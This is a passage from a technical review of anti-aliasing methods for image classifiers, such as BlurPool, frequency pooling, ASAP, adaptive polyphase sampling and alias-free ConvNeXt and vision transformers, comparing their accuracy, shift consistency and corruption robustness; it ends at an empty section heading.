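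Anti-aliasing strided convolutions takes more computation, because the network must now run them at stride 1, on four times as many positions. In the usual PyTorch version of ResNet-50, the three strided 3-by-3 convolutions after the first layer have 128, 256 and 512 channels and receive maps 56, 28 and 14 pixels wide. At stride 1, each needs about 0.35 billion more multiplications. Together they add about 1 billion to the network's roughly 4.1 billion, an increase of about a quarter.

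To limit this overhead, Zhang left the first strided convolution untreated in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNetV2, because it runs at full image resolution, where stride 1 is most demanding. He also left AlexNet's first layer, which has a stride of four, untreated. ResNet-50 therefore still aliases when it reduces the image from 224 to 112 pixels, and the blur protects only the four later halvings. The later blurs can't remove this aliasing, because it has already turned fine detail into false coarse detail, which a low-pass filter lets through.

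A blur can also remove detail that the task needs. Zhang tested this on a network that turns a labelled plan of a building's front into a realistic image, adding the blur to all eight downsampling and all eight upsampling layers. Without the blur, the number of vertical bars in a generated window changed as the plan moved sideways. Tri-3 kept the window the same and mostly preserved image quality, while longer filters made the output steadier but visibly reduced its quality. A classifier needs to produce only a label, so it can presumably tolerate more smoothing than a network that has to draw every pixel.

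In the most critical independent test, Azulay and Weiss ran Bin-5 versions of three ImageNet networks through their one-pixel protocols and judged the benefit relatively small. Both the anti-aliased and the original networks were close to invariant for photographs that resembled the training images. For the least typical photographs, a one-pixel shift of the crop still changed the anti-aliased networks' predicted class up to 20% of the time, compared with nearly 30% for networks without the blur. Zhang's consistency score averages over the whole validation set, where typical photographs are common, so it can be high even when predictions for unusual images are unstable.

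These 2019 results are for CNNs of at most 121 layers, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. The documentation for Zhang's code, *Antialiased CNNs* on PyPI, also describes copying a trained network's weights into the anti-aliased version and fine-tuning it, which takes less compute. His published gains all come from full training runs, and he tested no networks pretrained on much larger image collections.

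## Choosing the filter and where to put it

BlurPool puts the same fixed filter before every downsampling step it treats. Later designs changed the filter, where it is applied, or both. In all of these designs, a weaker blur lets more fine detail through to alias, while a stronger blur removes more of the detail that the coarser map could have held.

### When a blur is too strong

The row [0,0,16,0,0,0,16,0], with its ends wrapped around, has a bright spot every four pixels. This is the finest pattern that a map of half the resolution can hold. The table gives the values left after applying each of Zhang's filters and halving the resolution, first for this row and then for the same row shifted by one pixel.

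| Filter | Values kept | Values kept after a one-pixel shift | Gap between bright and dark before the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 16, 0, 16 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Tri-3 | 0, 8, 0, 8 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8 |
| Bin-5 | 2, 6, 2, 6 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Bin-7 | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 |

Without a filter, the shift makes the spots vanish and lowers the average from 8 to 0. With Tri-3, the average is 4 in both positions, so a longer filter can't make it any more stable for this pattern. Bin-5 and Bin-7 only reduce the contrast between the spots and their background, until a little noise would hide it.

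Too wide a blur also lowers the accuracy of trained networks. When Zou and colleagues widened a fixed blur in ResNet-101 from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5, consistency rose from 91.6% to 91.8%, but accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.7%, the same as with no blur. On video frames, which the network had not seen in training, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.0%, below the unmodified network's 67.6%. Zhang's ResNet-101 still gained half a point from Bin-5, so the width at which blur starts to hurt accuracy probably depends on the training run as well as the network.

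### Filters that adapt to the image

Zou and colleagues argue that no single filter suits a whole feature map, because one region may hold busy texture and another a clean edge. Their layer predicts a separate small filter for each position. It also divides the channels into eight groups and predicts a filter for each group, since some channels respond to edges and others to patches of colour. For position $(i,j)$ and a channel $c$ in group $g$, the output is

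$$Y^{c}_{i,j} = \sum_{p,q} w^{p,q}_{i,j,g}\, X^{c}_{i+p,\,j+q}.$$

A convolution computes the weights $w$ from the feature map, and a softmax makes them positive and sum to one. The filter is therefore a weighted average, which can't amplify any frequency. It doesn't have to blur, because the softmax can put nearly all the weight on the central pixel, so how much aliasing the layer removes depends on training. In the trained networks, the filters blurred more around fine detail, such as background trees, and less in smooth areas.

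On ResNet-101, the predicted 3-by-3 filter reached 79.0% accuracy and 91.8% consistency. The plain network reached 77.7% and 90.6%, and a fixed blur of the same size reached 78.4% and 91.6%. Most of the advantage comes from varying the filter across the image. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, a fixed blur and a single predicted filter for the whole image both gave 66.7%, while separate filters for each position gave 67.7%. Also varying the filter across channel groups added another 0.3 points.

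The layer adds 3% to 8% to the number of weights in a ResNet. Running time rises more. On an RTX 2070 graphics card, ResNet-101 took 6.4 milliseconds per image with the layer and 4.3 without it.

### Filters that grow stronger with depth

Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*, found that deeper feature maps contain a larger share of high frequencies in all three networks they examined. They therefore use a separate Gaussian filter for each downsampling step and require its width $\sigma$ to increase from each step to the next. The network learns the exact widths during training, and in ResNet-101 their initial values are 0.5 for the first step and 2.5 for the fifth.

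Each filter covers only 3 by 3 pixels. At $\sigma = 0.5$, its weights along one dimension are about [.11,.79,.11], so it barely blurs. At $\sigma = 2.5$ they are about [.32,.35,.32], which is nearly a plain average. This wider filter passes 30% of the fastest pixel-to-pixel alternation, with its sign reversed, whereas Tri-3 removes it. A wider Gaussian on a 3 by 3 grid therefore blurs more overall but does not always reduce aliasing.

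The design also replaces ReLU with a function called AA-ReLU, which flattens large values:

$$F(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le 0\\ x & 0<x<\alpha\\ \alpha\sin\!\left(\ln\frac{x}{\alpha}\right)+\alpha & \alpha\le x\le \alpha e^{\pi/2}\\ 2\alpha & x>\alpha e^{\pi/2}\end{cases}$$

The network learns $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 9, an input of 8.9 passes unchanged, 10 becomes 9.95, and every input above 43.3 becomes 18. This lowers the tall peaks that carry much of the fine detail. Hossain and colleagues describe the function as a second low-pass filter, though strictly a function that treats each value separately can't blur.

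They tested the combination on ImageNet-C against a plain ResNet-101, BlurPool with Bin-5, and Zou and colleagues' adaptive filters. Their "mCE" is a plain average of error rates over 17 corruptions, including two meant only for tuning. It doesn't divide the errors by AlexNet's, so it can't be compared with the mCE in other papers.

| ResNet-101 | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Pixelation |
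|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.37% | 61.08% | 68.91% | 60.20% | 54.34% |
| BlurPool | 77.40% | 58.48% | 64.45% | 61.25% | 48.75% |
| Adaptive filters | 79.32% | 58.04% | 65.32% | 60.05% | 46.68% |
| Depth-based filters and AA-ReLU | 81.45% | 56.36% | 61.45% | 60.01% | 44.24% |

The depth-based design has the lowest error on corrupted images, 4.7 points below the plain network. But it is also 4.1 points more accurate on clean images, so only 0.6 points of the improvement are specific to corrupted ones. The corresponding figure is 1.1 points for the adaptive filters and 2.6 for BlurPool, which left clean accuracy unchanged. By this measure, BlurPool, the simplest filter, improved robustness the most, while the later designs were better classifiers overall.

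The four-point gain in clean accuracy deserves some caution, as it is about twice the next largest in the table, which came from the adaptive filters. The ablation study, which removes one component at a time, also lists a network with max-pooling and ReLU that is apparently the same as the plain ResNet-101, yet its accuracy and all three consistency measures are exactly one point below the main results. This looks like a copying mistake. The same study gives further evidence against strong blurs, as moving from 3-by-3 to 7-by-7 filters lowered accuracy from 81.45% to 76.15% and consistency from 94.11% to 88.96%.

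A training epoch on ImageNet took 22.6 minutes with the depth-based design, 24.9 with the adaptive filters and 16.3 for the plain network.

### Blurring only where the network can't learn to

An ordinary convolution can act as a blur if its learned weights form one, as *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) also points out. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021), Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues used this to decide where to put a fixed filter. They trace the path back from each subsampling step to the last operation that could have created fine detail, either a ReLU or a point where two branches of the network merge. If a convolution on that path is large enough to learn a blur, they add no fixed filter there.

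In ResNet-50, the part most vulnerable to aliasing is the skip connection, a branch that carries a block's input past its main layers and adds it to their output. Where a block halves the resolution, this branch uses a strided convolution with a 1-by-1 filter. Because the filter covers only one pixel, it scales all frequencies equally and can't learn to blur. The network's first layer has a 7-by-7 filter, which is large enough to learn a blur.

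The experiments fit this reasoning. The plain ResNet-50 reached 76.49% accuracy, averaged over three runs. A 3-by-3 blur on only the strided skip connections raised it to 77.15%, while a blur on the first layer lowered it to 76.10%. Blurring every convolutional layer lowered accuracy by at least two points, and 7-by-7 blurs both before and after each layer reduced it to 61.5%. The best combination, which filters every strided step except the first layer, reached 77.47%. EfficientNet-B0 has no strided 1-by-1 convolutions, and its gain was much smaller, from 76.40% to 76.65%.

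Vasconcelos and colleagues also moved the filter, blurring and subsampling before the ReLU instead of blurring after it as BlurPool does. They argue that the detail a ReLU creates does no harm until the next subsampling, so the layers in between should be able to use it.

The filters add no trainable weights. They also add almost no computation on the skip connections. A 1-by-1 convolution only mixes channels, so a program can blur and subsample first, then convolve the smaller map. The 3-by-3 convolutions in the main path must still run at full resolution, as they do with BlurPool.

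On ImageNet-C, the paper compares its network with the published scores of a plain ResNet-50 and of BlurPool. The last column below shows a plain ResNet-50 that the team trained with its own code, whose results appear only in an appendix. All figures except the clean error are corruption errors relative to AlexNet.

| | Plain, published | BlurPool | Selective filters, 90 epochs | Plain, retrained for 180 epochs |
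|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 73 | 68 | 70 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 74 | 72 | 71 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 78 | 82 | 79 |
| Frost | 75 | 72 | 62 | 69 |
| Fog | 66 | 63 | 50 | 51 |
| Elastic distortion | 85 | 86 | 81 | 81 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 71 | 81 | 81 |
| JPEG compression | 77 | 71 | 66 | 67 |
| mCE, all 15 | 76.7 | 73.4 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Clean error | 23.9% | 23.0% | 22.5% | 22.6% |

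mCE improves by 6.7 points over the plain network and 3.4 over BlurPool. But the retrained plain network already scores 71.2, so the filters account for roughly one point and the training code for most of the rest. The training code also accounts for almost all of the large improvement on fog and of the loss on pixelation. The two runs differ in length, which makes the comparison slightly less exact. Frost alone accounts for nearly half of the net difference between them.

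Networks trained for 180 epochs with RandAugment, a method that distorts training images at random, give a fairer comparison. The filters lowered mCE from 67.4 to 65.5 and the clean error from 22.8% to 21.6%. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 differ by about 1.3 points of mCE for each point of clean error. At that rate, the better clean accuracy would explain 1.6 of the 1.9 points. The gains were largest on glass blur, zoom blur and pixelation, while the error on noisy images barely changed. The filters also raised accuracy slightly on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs, from 64.6% to 65.2%, and on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, from 24.4% to 25.2%.

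### Cutting frequencies directly

A small blur only approximates the ideal filter with its sharp cut-off. A second family of designs applies that filter exactly, by working on the frequencies themselves. To halve a 56-by-56 feature map:

1. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites the map as a sum of waves. The result is a 56-by-56 grid of coefficients, one for each wave.
2. The program moves the slow waves to the centre of the grid, keeps the central 28 by 28 coefficients and discards the rest.
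3. An inverse transform turns the 28-by-28 grid back into an ordinary feature map.

No subsampling step follows, since the smaller grid of coefficients already describes a smaller map. In one dimension, *Frequency Pooling* writes the operation as

$$y = \tfrac{1}{n}\,F_m^{*}\,D\,F_n\,x,$$

where $F_n$ transforms the $n$ input values, $D$ keeps the $m$ lowest frequencies and $F_m^{*}$ transforms them back. The paper proves that no alias-free method of downsampling allows a more accurate reconstruction of the input. Any such method loses the high frequencies, and this one loses nothing else.

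The proof of shift equivariance covers only one pooling step, and a ResNet has several. When $m$ is even, the cut also separates one frequency from its mirror image, which leaves a small error. Deleting that frequency would remove the error, but the paper keeps the frequency to preserve information.

Frequency pooling performed about as well as BlurPool. On a 200-category subset of ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 76.05% accuracy and 82.63% consistency with frequency pooling, 76.12% and 82.26% with BlurPool, and 74.44% and 80.17% with neither. Removing more frequencies lowered accuracy. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 scored 73.9% when each downsampling step kept the lowest 50% of frequencies along each dimension, 73.5% when it kept 37.5%, and 62.6% when it kept 25%. *Frequency Pooling* tested robustness to shifts but not to corruptions.

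Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, proposed nearly the same operation, known as FLC pooling, as a defence against adversarial attacks.

A sharp frequency cutoff causes ringing, which appears as ripples on either side of an edge. An edge is a sum of many waves, and the high-frequency waves cancel the ripples left by the low-frequency ones. Removing the high-frequency waves therefore leaves the ripples in the image. The table shows the results of different ways of halving the length of a row of eight zeros followed by eight ones, with wrapped ends.

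| Method | Eight values after halving |
|---|---|
| Plain subsampling | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Tri-3 blur, then subsampling | .25, 0, 0, 0, .75, 1, 1, 1 |
| Sharp frequency cut | .25, −.08, .06, −.08, .75, 1.08, .94, 1.08 |
| Frequency cut with a Hamming window | .29, −.05, .03, 0, .71, 1.05, .97, 1 |

The sharp cut gives negative values where the input was zero and values above 1 where it was one. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, found such ripples around objects in downsampled images and introduced ASAP (aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling) to remove them. Before the cut, ASAP multiplies the centred spectrum by a Hamming window,

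$$H(n) = \alpha - (1-\alpha)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{N}\right),\quad \alpha = \tfrac{25}{46},$$

where $N$ is the number of values and $n$ counts from one end of the spectrum. The window is 1 at the slowest wave and has fallen to 0.54 at the point of the cut, so the waves next to the cut are already weaker when it removes their neighbours. Multiplying the whole spectrum by this window has exactly the same effect as blurring the row with weights of about [.23,.54,.23], which is close to Tri-3. ASAP is in effect a light blur followed by an exact cut. In the row above it shrinks the ripples without removing them all, while on the paper's test images they disappear from view. ASAP also transposes the map before every other transform, because repeated transforms had made images drift slightly to one side.

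The extra transforms roughly double training time. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) has since used both ASAP and BlurPool in medical imaging networks, to keep such artefacts out of the networks' explanations of a diagnosis.

### Does less aliasing mean lower corruption error?

FLC pooling and ASAP remove all aliasing from a downsampling step, so they are the cleanest test of this claim. In the first such test, the FLC study, the method raised the accuracy of a small ResNet trained normally on CIFAR-10 only from 74.38% to 74.70% on corrupted images, and lowered it by 0.4 points on clean ones. Grabinski and colleagues concluded that removing aliasing alone is not enough and that networks also need adversarial training.

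Their strongest results come from adversarial training and concern attacks rather than corruptions such as noise or fog. They trained networks on images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. Networks trained this way often learn to resist FGSM but not stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The plain network ended with 90% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under a stronger attack that takes many small steps. Under the stronger attack, BlurPool reached 1.3%, the adaptive filters 0.2% and FLC pooling 38.4%. FLC pooling's clean accuracy was 84.8%, against 90.8% for the plain network. This is good evidence that alias-free downsampling stabilises FGSM training.

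The ASAP study returned to normal training and found more. Over five CIFAR-10 runs per network, ASAP raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.8 points in ResNet-18, 2.8 in a wider ResNet and 3.2 in the type of small ResNet that had gained only 0.3 in the FLC study. MobileNet-v2 gained 0.2. Clean accuracy moved by less than 0.3 points in all four, so this is the best support for the claim. The ImageNet results are much larger:

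| Network | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, ASAP | Corrupted images, plain | Corrupted images, FLC pooling | Corrupted images, ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.56% | 69.53% | 34.37% | 40.19% | 40.33% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.85% | 77.12% | 40.80% | 50.51% | 50.76% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.25% | 78.11% | 46.09% | 52.91% | 53.13% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.29% | 79.68% | 45.23% | 48.48% | 48.99% |
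| MobileNet-v2 | 71.36% | 66.83% | 34.13% | 34.70% | 35.10% |

A ten-point gain for ResNet-50 would be four times what Zhang measured for BlurPool (39.4% to 41.9%). However, the plain networks are PyTorch's pretrained ones, whereas the team trained the FLC and ASAP networks itself, once each, and included no BlurPool network. Vasconcelos and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50 beat the published one by 5.5 points of mCE, or over four points of accuracy, without any filter, so part of the ASAP gain could also come from retraining. Published baselines differ too. Hossain and colleagues' plain ResNet-101 has an average error of 60.0% over the 15 standard corruptions, while the PyTorch version in the table has 53.9% with almost the same clean accuracy.

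MobileNet-v2 is the clearest counterexample. Its pooling no longer aliases, but its accuracy fell 4.5 points on clean images and rose one point on corrupted ones. The gap between the two narrowed mostly because clean accuracy fell.

The effect of filtering also depends on the type of corruption. BlurPool raised error on motion blur by 0.2 points in Zhang's tests and 1.1 points in Hossain and colleagues' tests, and the selective filters raised it from 79 to 82. The adaptive and depth-based designs left it almost unchanged. BlurPool also slightly raised error on elastic distortion in both sets of tests.

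The case for low-pass filtering is strongest for noise, which Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) studied on its own in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*. They prove that when a network's first filter is low-pass with width $k$, the noise energy it lets through falls at least as fast as $1/k^2$. Blurring an image and then downsampling it by a factor $s$ reduces the noise energy per output pixel by a factor of $s^2$, so shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels per side leaves about a third of the noise energy in each pixel.

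They also trained ResNet-50 variants on five small datasets and tested them on noisy images. In the downsampling path, variant C uses the strided 1-by-1 convolution that Vasconcelos and colleagues had singled out, while variant D averages neighbouring values before the 1-by-1 convolution. D was more accurate on all five test sets, by 1.3 to 12.7 points, although results on one of them varied so much between runs that the gap could be chance. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling near the input also improved accuracy on all five, by 0.7 to 15.8 points.

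The evidence from 1,174 pretrained models is harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues score each model by how many places it rises in the ranking when they add noise. A vision transformer that cuts images into patches 32 pixels wide rises 506 places, while its counterpart with 16-pixel patches rises 375. But the 16-pixel model is still more accurate on noisy images, at 62.2% against 58.4%. The 32-pixel model rises further mainly because it starts lower, at 74.9% on clean images against 79.2%.

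## Networks built to be exactly shift-invariant

Low-pass filters make a network more consistent under shifts, but a later ReLU can undo part of the benefit, as Azulay and Weiss's example showed. Chaman and Dokmanić show that this happens even with an ideal filter. A cosine wave that repeats every 16 pixels is too slow to alias when the resolution halves, so the filter leaves it unchanged. Keeping every second value gives eight numbers that sum to zero, whether or not the wave is first shifted by one pixel. After a ReLU, the sum is 2.41 without the shift and 2.61 with it.

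Adaptive polyphase sampling achieves shift invariance by keeping the same values however the image is shifted, and alias-free networks achieve it by preventing aliasing in the nonlinear functions as well as the downsampling steps.

### Choosing the sampling grid from the values

To halve a row of numbers, a network can keep either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered positions. Ordinary subsampling always keeps the same ones. Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), the method that Chaman and Dokmanić propose, compares the two sets and keeps the one with the larger norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. If $y_k$ is the set of values on grid $k$, then

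$$y_{\mathrm{APS}} = y_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_k \lVert y_k \rVert_2 .$$

The table shows this rule applied to a row of eight numbers, and then to the same row shifted one pixel to the right, with the last number wrapped around to the front.

| | Row | Odd positions | Sum of squares | Even positions | Sum of squares | APS keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, 0, 1, 5 | 3, 0, 2, 1 | 14 | 1, 4, 0, 5 | 42 | 1, 4, 0, 5 |
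| Shifted | 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, 0, 1 | 5, 1, 4, 0 | 42 | 3, 0, 2, 1 | 14 | 5, 1, 4, 0 |

The shift moves every value from one set to the other. Since the norm doesn't depend on the order of the values, APS selects the same four numbers both times, only rotated by one place. Plain subsampling keeps the odd positions, so its average changes from 1.5 to 2.5, while the APS average is 2.5 in both cases. A ReLU and the next APS step then have the same effect on both versions. If the network ends with global average pooling, its output is identical.

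The average of the whole row is 2, so the APS result is still off by 0.5. APS doesn't remove aliasing and only makes it the same for every shift, so Chaman and Dokmanić also tested APS with a blur before it.

An image has four possible grids at stride two, and $s^2$ at stride $s$. APS computes one norm over all channels and uses the same grid for every channel. In a ResNet, the skip connection has to use the same grid as the main path, since otherwise the network would add values from different positions. The exact rule for selecting the grid made little difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10. Chaman and Dokmanić tried five rules, with nine training runs each, and mean accuracy stayed between 93.9% and 94.1%, even when APS kept the grid with the smallest norm.

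They trained ResNet-18 with each method and measured consistency under random cyclic shifts of up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet.

| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 consistency | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet consistency | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.88% | 91.96% | 80.39% | 64.88% |
| 5-by-5 blur | 98.19% | 94.28% | 87.88% | 66.85% |
| APS | 100% | 93.97% | 100% | 67.05% |
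| APS and 5-by-5 blur | 100% | 94.48% | 99.98% | 67.52% |

The missing 0.02% comes from ten of the 50,000 images, in which two grids had the same norm. APS networks score 100% even before training, which confirms that the invariance comes from the architecture.

The two-point gain in accuracy is less certain. These networks trained on randomly mirrored images but not on shifted ones, which probably explains why the plain ResNet-18 reached only 64.9% on ImageNet, compared with roughly 70% for the standard version. When Chaman and Dokmanić added random shifts to the CIFAR-10 training images, the plain ResNet-18 reached 94.3% accuracy, and a version with APS and a small blur reached 94.6%. For ResNet-50, the plain network scored higher, with 94.8% against 94.4%. APS and the blur still raised consistency from about 98% to 100%. Training on shifted images therefore seems to give a network the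 accuracy benefit of APS and most of its consistency.

Learned consistency is also less reliable on images unlike the training images. On CIFAR-10 images turned upside down, consistency fell from 97.8% to 84.9% for a network trained on shifted images and from 98.2% to 89.2% for one with the 5-by-5 blur, while APS stayed at 100%. APS therefore avoids the problem Azulay and Weiss raised, that networks learn invariance only for images like those they were trained on. But the APS network classified only 44.8% of the upside-down images correctly, compared with 46.2% for the blurred network.

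APS adds no trainable weights. It raised the time for one ImageNet-sized image from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds on a V100 graphics card.

### Crop shifts and fractional shifts

The guarantee holds only if the shifted image contains exactly the same values, so it fails for crop shifts, which replace some values at the border. On CIFAR-10 crop shifts, ResNet-18 reached 95.12% consistency with APS and 95.13% with the 5-by-5 blur. Over the four ResNets that Chaman and Dokmanić tested, APS clearly beat this blur in two, tied in one and lost in one. Adding APS to the blur raised consistency in all four, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Even cyclic shifts cause small errors when a feature map has an odd width, because the alternation between odd and even positions breaks where the ends meet. Consistency was 98.1% with images 30 pixels wide, which lead to such maps.

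Fractional shifts cause a more basic failure. Shifting the row [1,0,−1,0], one cycle of a wave, by half a pixel gives [.71,.71,−.71,−.71], since the new samples lie between the old ones. APS keeps 1 and −1 before the shift, but .71 and −.71 after it, whichever grid it picks. A ReLU followed by averaging then gives .5 before the shift and .35 after. No rule for choosing a grid can recover the original values, because neither grid contains them after the shift.

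### Alias-free activations

Michaeli and colleagues also aimed for invariance to fractional shifts, which requires every layer to act on the stored samples as if it acted on the smooth signal behind them. Convolutions already do this, and so does downsampling if an ideal low-pass filter precedes it. Activation functions, the nonlinear functions between layers, are harder to handle. The sharp corner in a ReLU creates arbitrarily high frequencies, and no finite grid can represent all of them. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many newer networks, also creates frequencies without limit.

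A polynomial creates only a limited range of new frequencies. A polynomial of degree $d$ produces frequencies up to $d$ times the highest one in its input, so a fine enough grid can hold them. Michaeli and colleagues replace each activation with four steps:

1. Upsample the map by a factor of $(d+1)/2$.
2. Apply the polynomial to each value.
3. Remove all frequencies above the limit of the original grid.
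4. Downsample the map to its original size.

For degree two, the upsampling factor is 1.5. The input then has frequencies up to $2\pi/3$ on the finer grid, and squaring extends them to $4\pi/3$. The grid can represent only frequencies below $\pi$, so the excess folds back into the range from $2\pi/3$ to $\pi$. The filter in step 3 removes that range, and what remains has no aliasing.

The upsampling is necessary even for polynomial activations. Chaman and Dokmanić showed that squaring doesn't cause the problem that ReLU does. For example, the squares of [1,0,−1,0] and of its half-pixel shift both sum to 2. They state that this holds for every whole-number power, but it fails for the fourth, where the sums are 2 and 1. The fourth power of this wave contains a wave four times as fast, which completes a full cycle between neighbouring samples and so looks like a constant. Upsampling the row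 to eight values first makes the fourth powers average .375 with and without the shift.

Michaeli and colleagues built their Alias-Free Convnet from ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN that borrows features from vision transformers. They trained each intermediate version on ImageNet, with cyclic padding throughout. In the table, each version below APS also includes the changes in the rows between it and APS.

| ConvNeXt | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
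|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.12% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| APS | 82.11% | 100.0% | 93.2% |
| Polynomial activations | 81.77% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Ideal filter before downsampling | 78.99% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Extra activation before the first filter | 81.51% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Alias-free layer normalisation | 80.66% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Upsampling around each activation | 81.04% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Adding the filters alone lowered accuracy by almost three points. ConvNeXt reduces the resolution fourfold in its first layer, before any activation, so a filter there effectively blurs the input image. Adding an activation before the filter recovered most of the loss. This makes sense because squaring a high-frequency wave adds a constant to the feature map. The constant passes through the filter, so the map still contains evidence of the detail.

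Changing layer normalisation was the other main cause of lost accuracy. ConvNeXt divides the values at each pixel by their standard deviation, a nonlinear step that also causes aliasing. The alias-free version instead divides the whole map by a single number. Michaeli and colleagues suspect that normalising each pixel separately had served as a useful extra nonlinearity.

They also measured accuracy under the worst shift for each image, as Zhang had. For cyclic shifts of up to 31 whole pixels in each direction, the plain network scored 76.6%, APS 82.1% and the alias-free network 81.0%. For fractional shifts of up to one pixel, the scores were 77.8%, 76.3% and 81.0%. APS did slightly worse than the plain network on fractional shifts, which it can't handle, while the alias-free network was unaffected.

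The alias-free guarantee covers only cyclic shifts, with ideal interpolation between pixels. Michaeli and colleagues argue that this still matches some real cases, such as an object moving against a uniform background or a panoramic camera turning. A lens also acts as a low-pass filter before the sensor samples the light, although the camera's later nonlinear processing may undo some of that benefit. No network can guarantee invariance to crop shifts, because the object may leave the frame. Even so, for crop shifts of up to 10 pixels, the alias-free network's worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points higher than the plain network's and 2 points higher than that of APS.

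Accuracy on unshifted images is about one point lower, and training and classification are much slower. Training took 418 hours on eight A6000 graphics cards, compared with 84 for the plain network and 93 for APS. Classifying one image took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4.

### Why vision transformers are not shift-invariant

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each one into a list of numbers, or token. The tokens then pass through blocks that contain self-attention, which combines information across tokens, and a small fully connected network, which processes each token separately. With 16-pixel patches, cutting and encoding the patches is the same operation as a convolution with a 16-pixel filter and a stride of 16, so it is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 16 pixels in each direction, or one offset in 256.

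Several later parts of the network add to the problem. Position codes mark where each patch came from, so an object gets different codes when it moves to another patch. Some transformers, such as Swin, save computation by restricting attention to fixed square windows of tokens, so a shift can move an object's tokens into different windows.

Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023), in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, count global self-attention, normalisation and the fully connected layers as shift-equivariant, whereas Michaeli and Soudry do not. The two groups consider different shifts. A shift by a whole number of tokens only reorders the tokens, and these layers treat tokens the same way in any order. A one-pixel shift is a sixteenth of a token, and no reordering can reproduce it. If the tokens are samples of a smooth signal, the shifted tokens are mixtures of the old ones.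 Softmax attention exponentiates each comparison between two tokens, and exponentiating a mixture gives a different result from mixing the exponentials, so attention is not equivariant to these shifts.

*Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea behind APS to vision transformers. Its network considers every offset of the patch grid and keeps the tokens that maximise a shift-invariant function. It chooses the attention windows in a similar way, by their energy, and uses redesigned position codes and a redesigned patch-merging step. Ding and colleagues also adapted polyphase sampling to transformers. Both designs guarantee consistency for whole-pixel cyclic shifts, but they have the same limits as APS on crop shifts and fractional shifts.

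### Smoothing the output of attention

Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer*, tried a partial remedy closer to BlurPool. They regard self-attention as a kind of resampling, and smooth its output in the early blocks with a 3-by-3 filter. The filter is a weighted mix of eight fixed filters, mostly Gaussian blurs. A small convolution predicts the weights, and batch normalisation follows the filter.

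The filter raised the accuracy of Swin-T, a small Swin model, from 81.2% to 82.0%. A fixed Gaussian blur gave 81.5%. The position of the filter mattered more than its type:

| Position of the filter in Swin-T | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filter | 81.2% |
| After the patch embedding | 81.0% |
| After attention | 82.0% |
| After attention and the skip connection | 79.8% |
| After patch merging, which reduces the resolution | 79.5% |

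A filter placed directly after attention leaves the input carried by the skip connection unblurred, while a filter placed after the two branches merge blurs both. Smoothing only the last two of the four stages lowered accuracy to 80.6%. As with CNNs, blurring helps only where the network has another way to keep the detail.

The gains were larger for smaller networks and smaller training sets. DeiT-S, a standard vision transformer, gained 0.9 points, and DeiT-B, which has four times as many weights, gained 0.6. Swin-T gained 0.8 and Swin-S, which is nearly twice as large, gained 0.5. When Qian and colleagues trained Swin-T on 10% of ImageNet, it gained 3.2 points, and on 50% it gained 1.3. These runs lasted 100 epochs instead of 300, so they aren't exactly comparable with the 0.8-point gain on the full set. Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, since accuracy varied by about half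 a point over ten runs of a version whose mix of filters left out the edge-preserving ones.

Qian and colleagues report no consistency scores, but they tested Swin-T on ImageNet-C, where its mCE fell from 60.7 to 59.8 with the filter. If mCE changes by about 1.3 points for each point of clean error, the filter's better clean accuracy would explain the whole improvement. Error fell most on pixelation (67.0 to 63.9), brightness (47.8 to 45.2) and JPEG compression (64.1 to 61.5), but rose on frost (52.8 to 57.1).

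They also conclude that the plain Swin-T handles pixelation and JPEG compression worse than an anti-aliased ResNet-50, but they appear to have compared figures in different units. The Swin-T figures average exactly to that model's mCE, so they are errors relative to AlexNet, while the ResNet-50 figures beside them are raw error rates. On the relative scale, a ResNet-50 with Bin-5 scores about 71 on both corruptions, which is worse than the plain Swin-T.

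### The Alias-Free ViT

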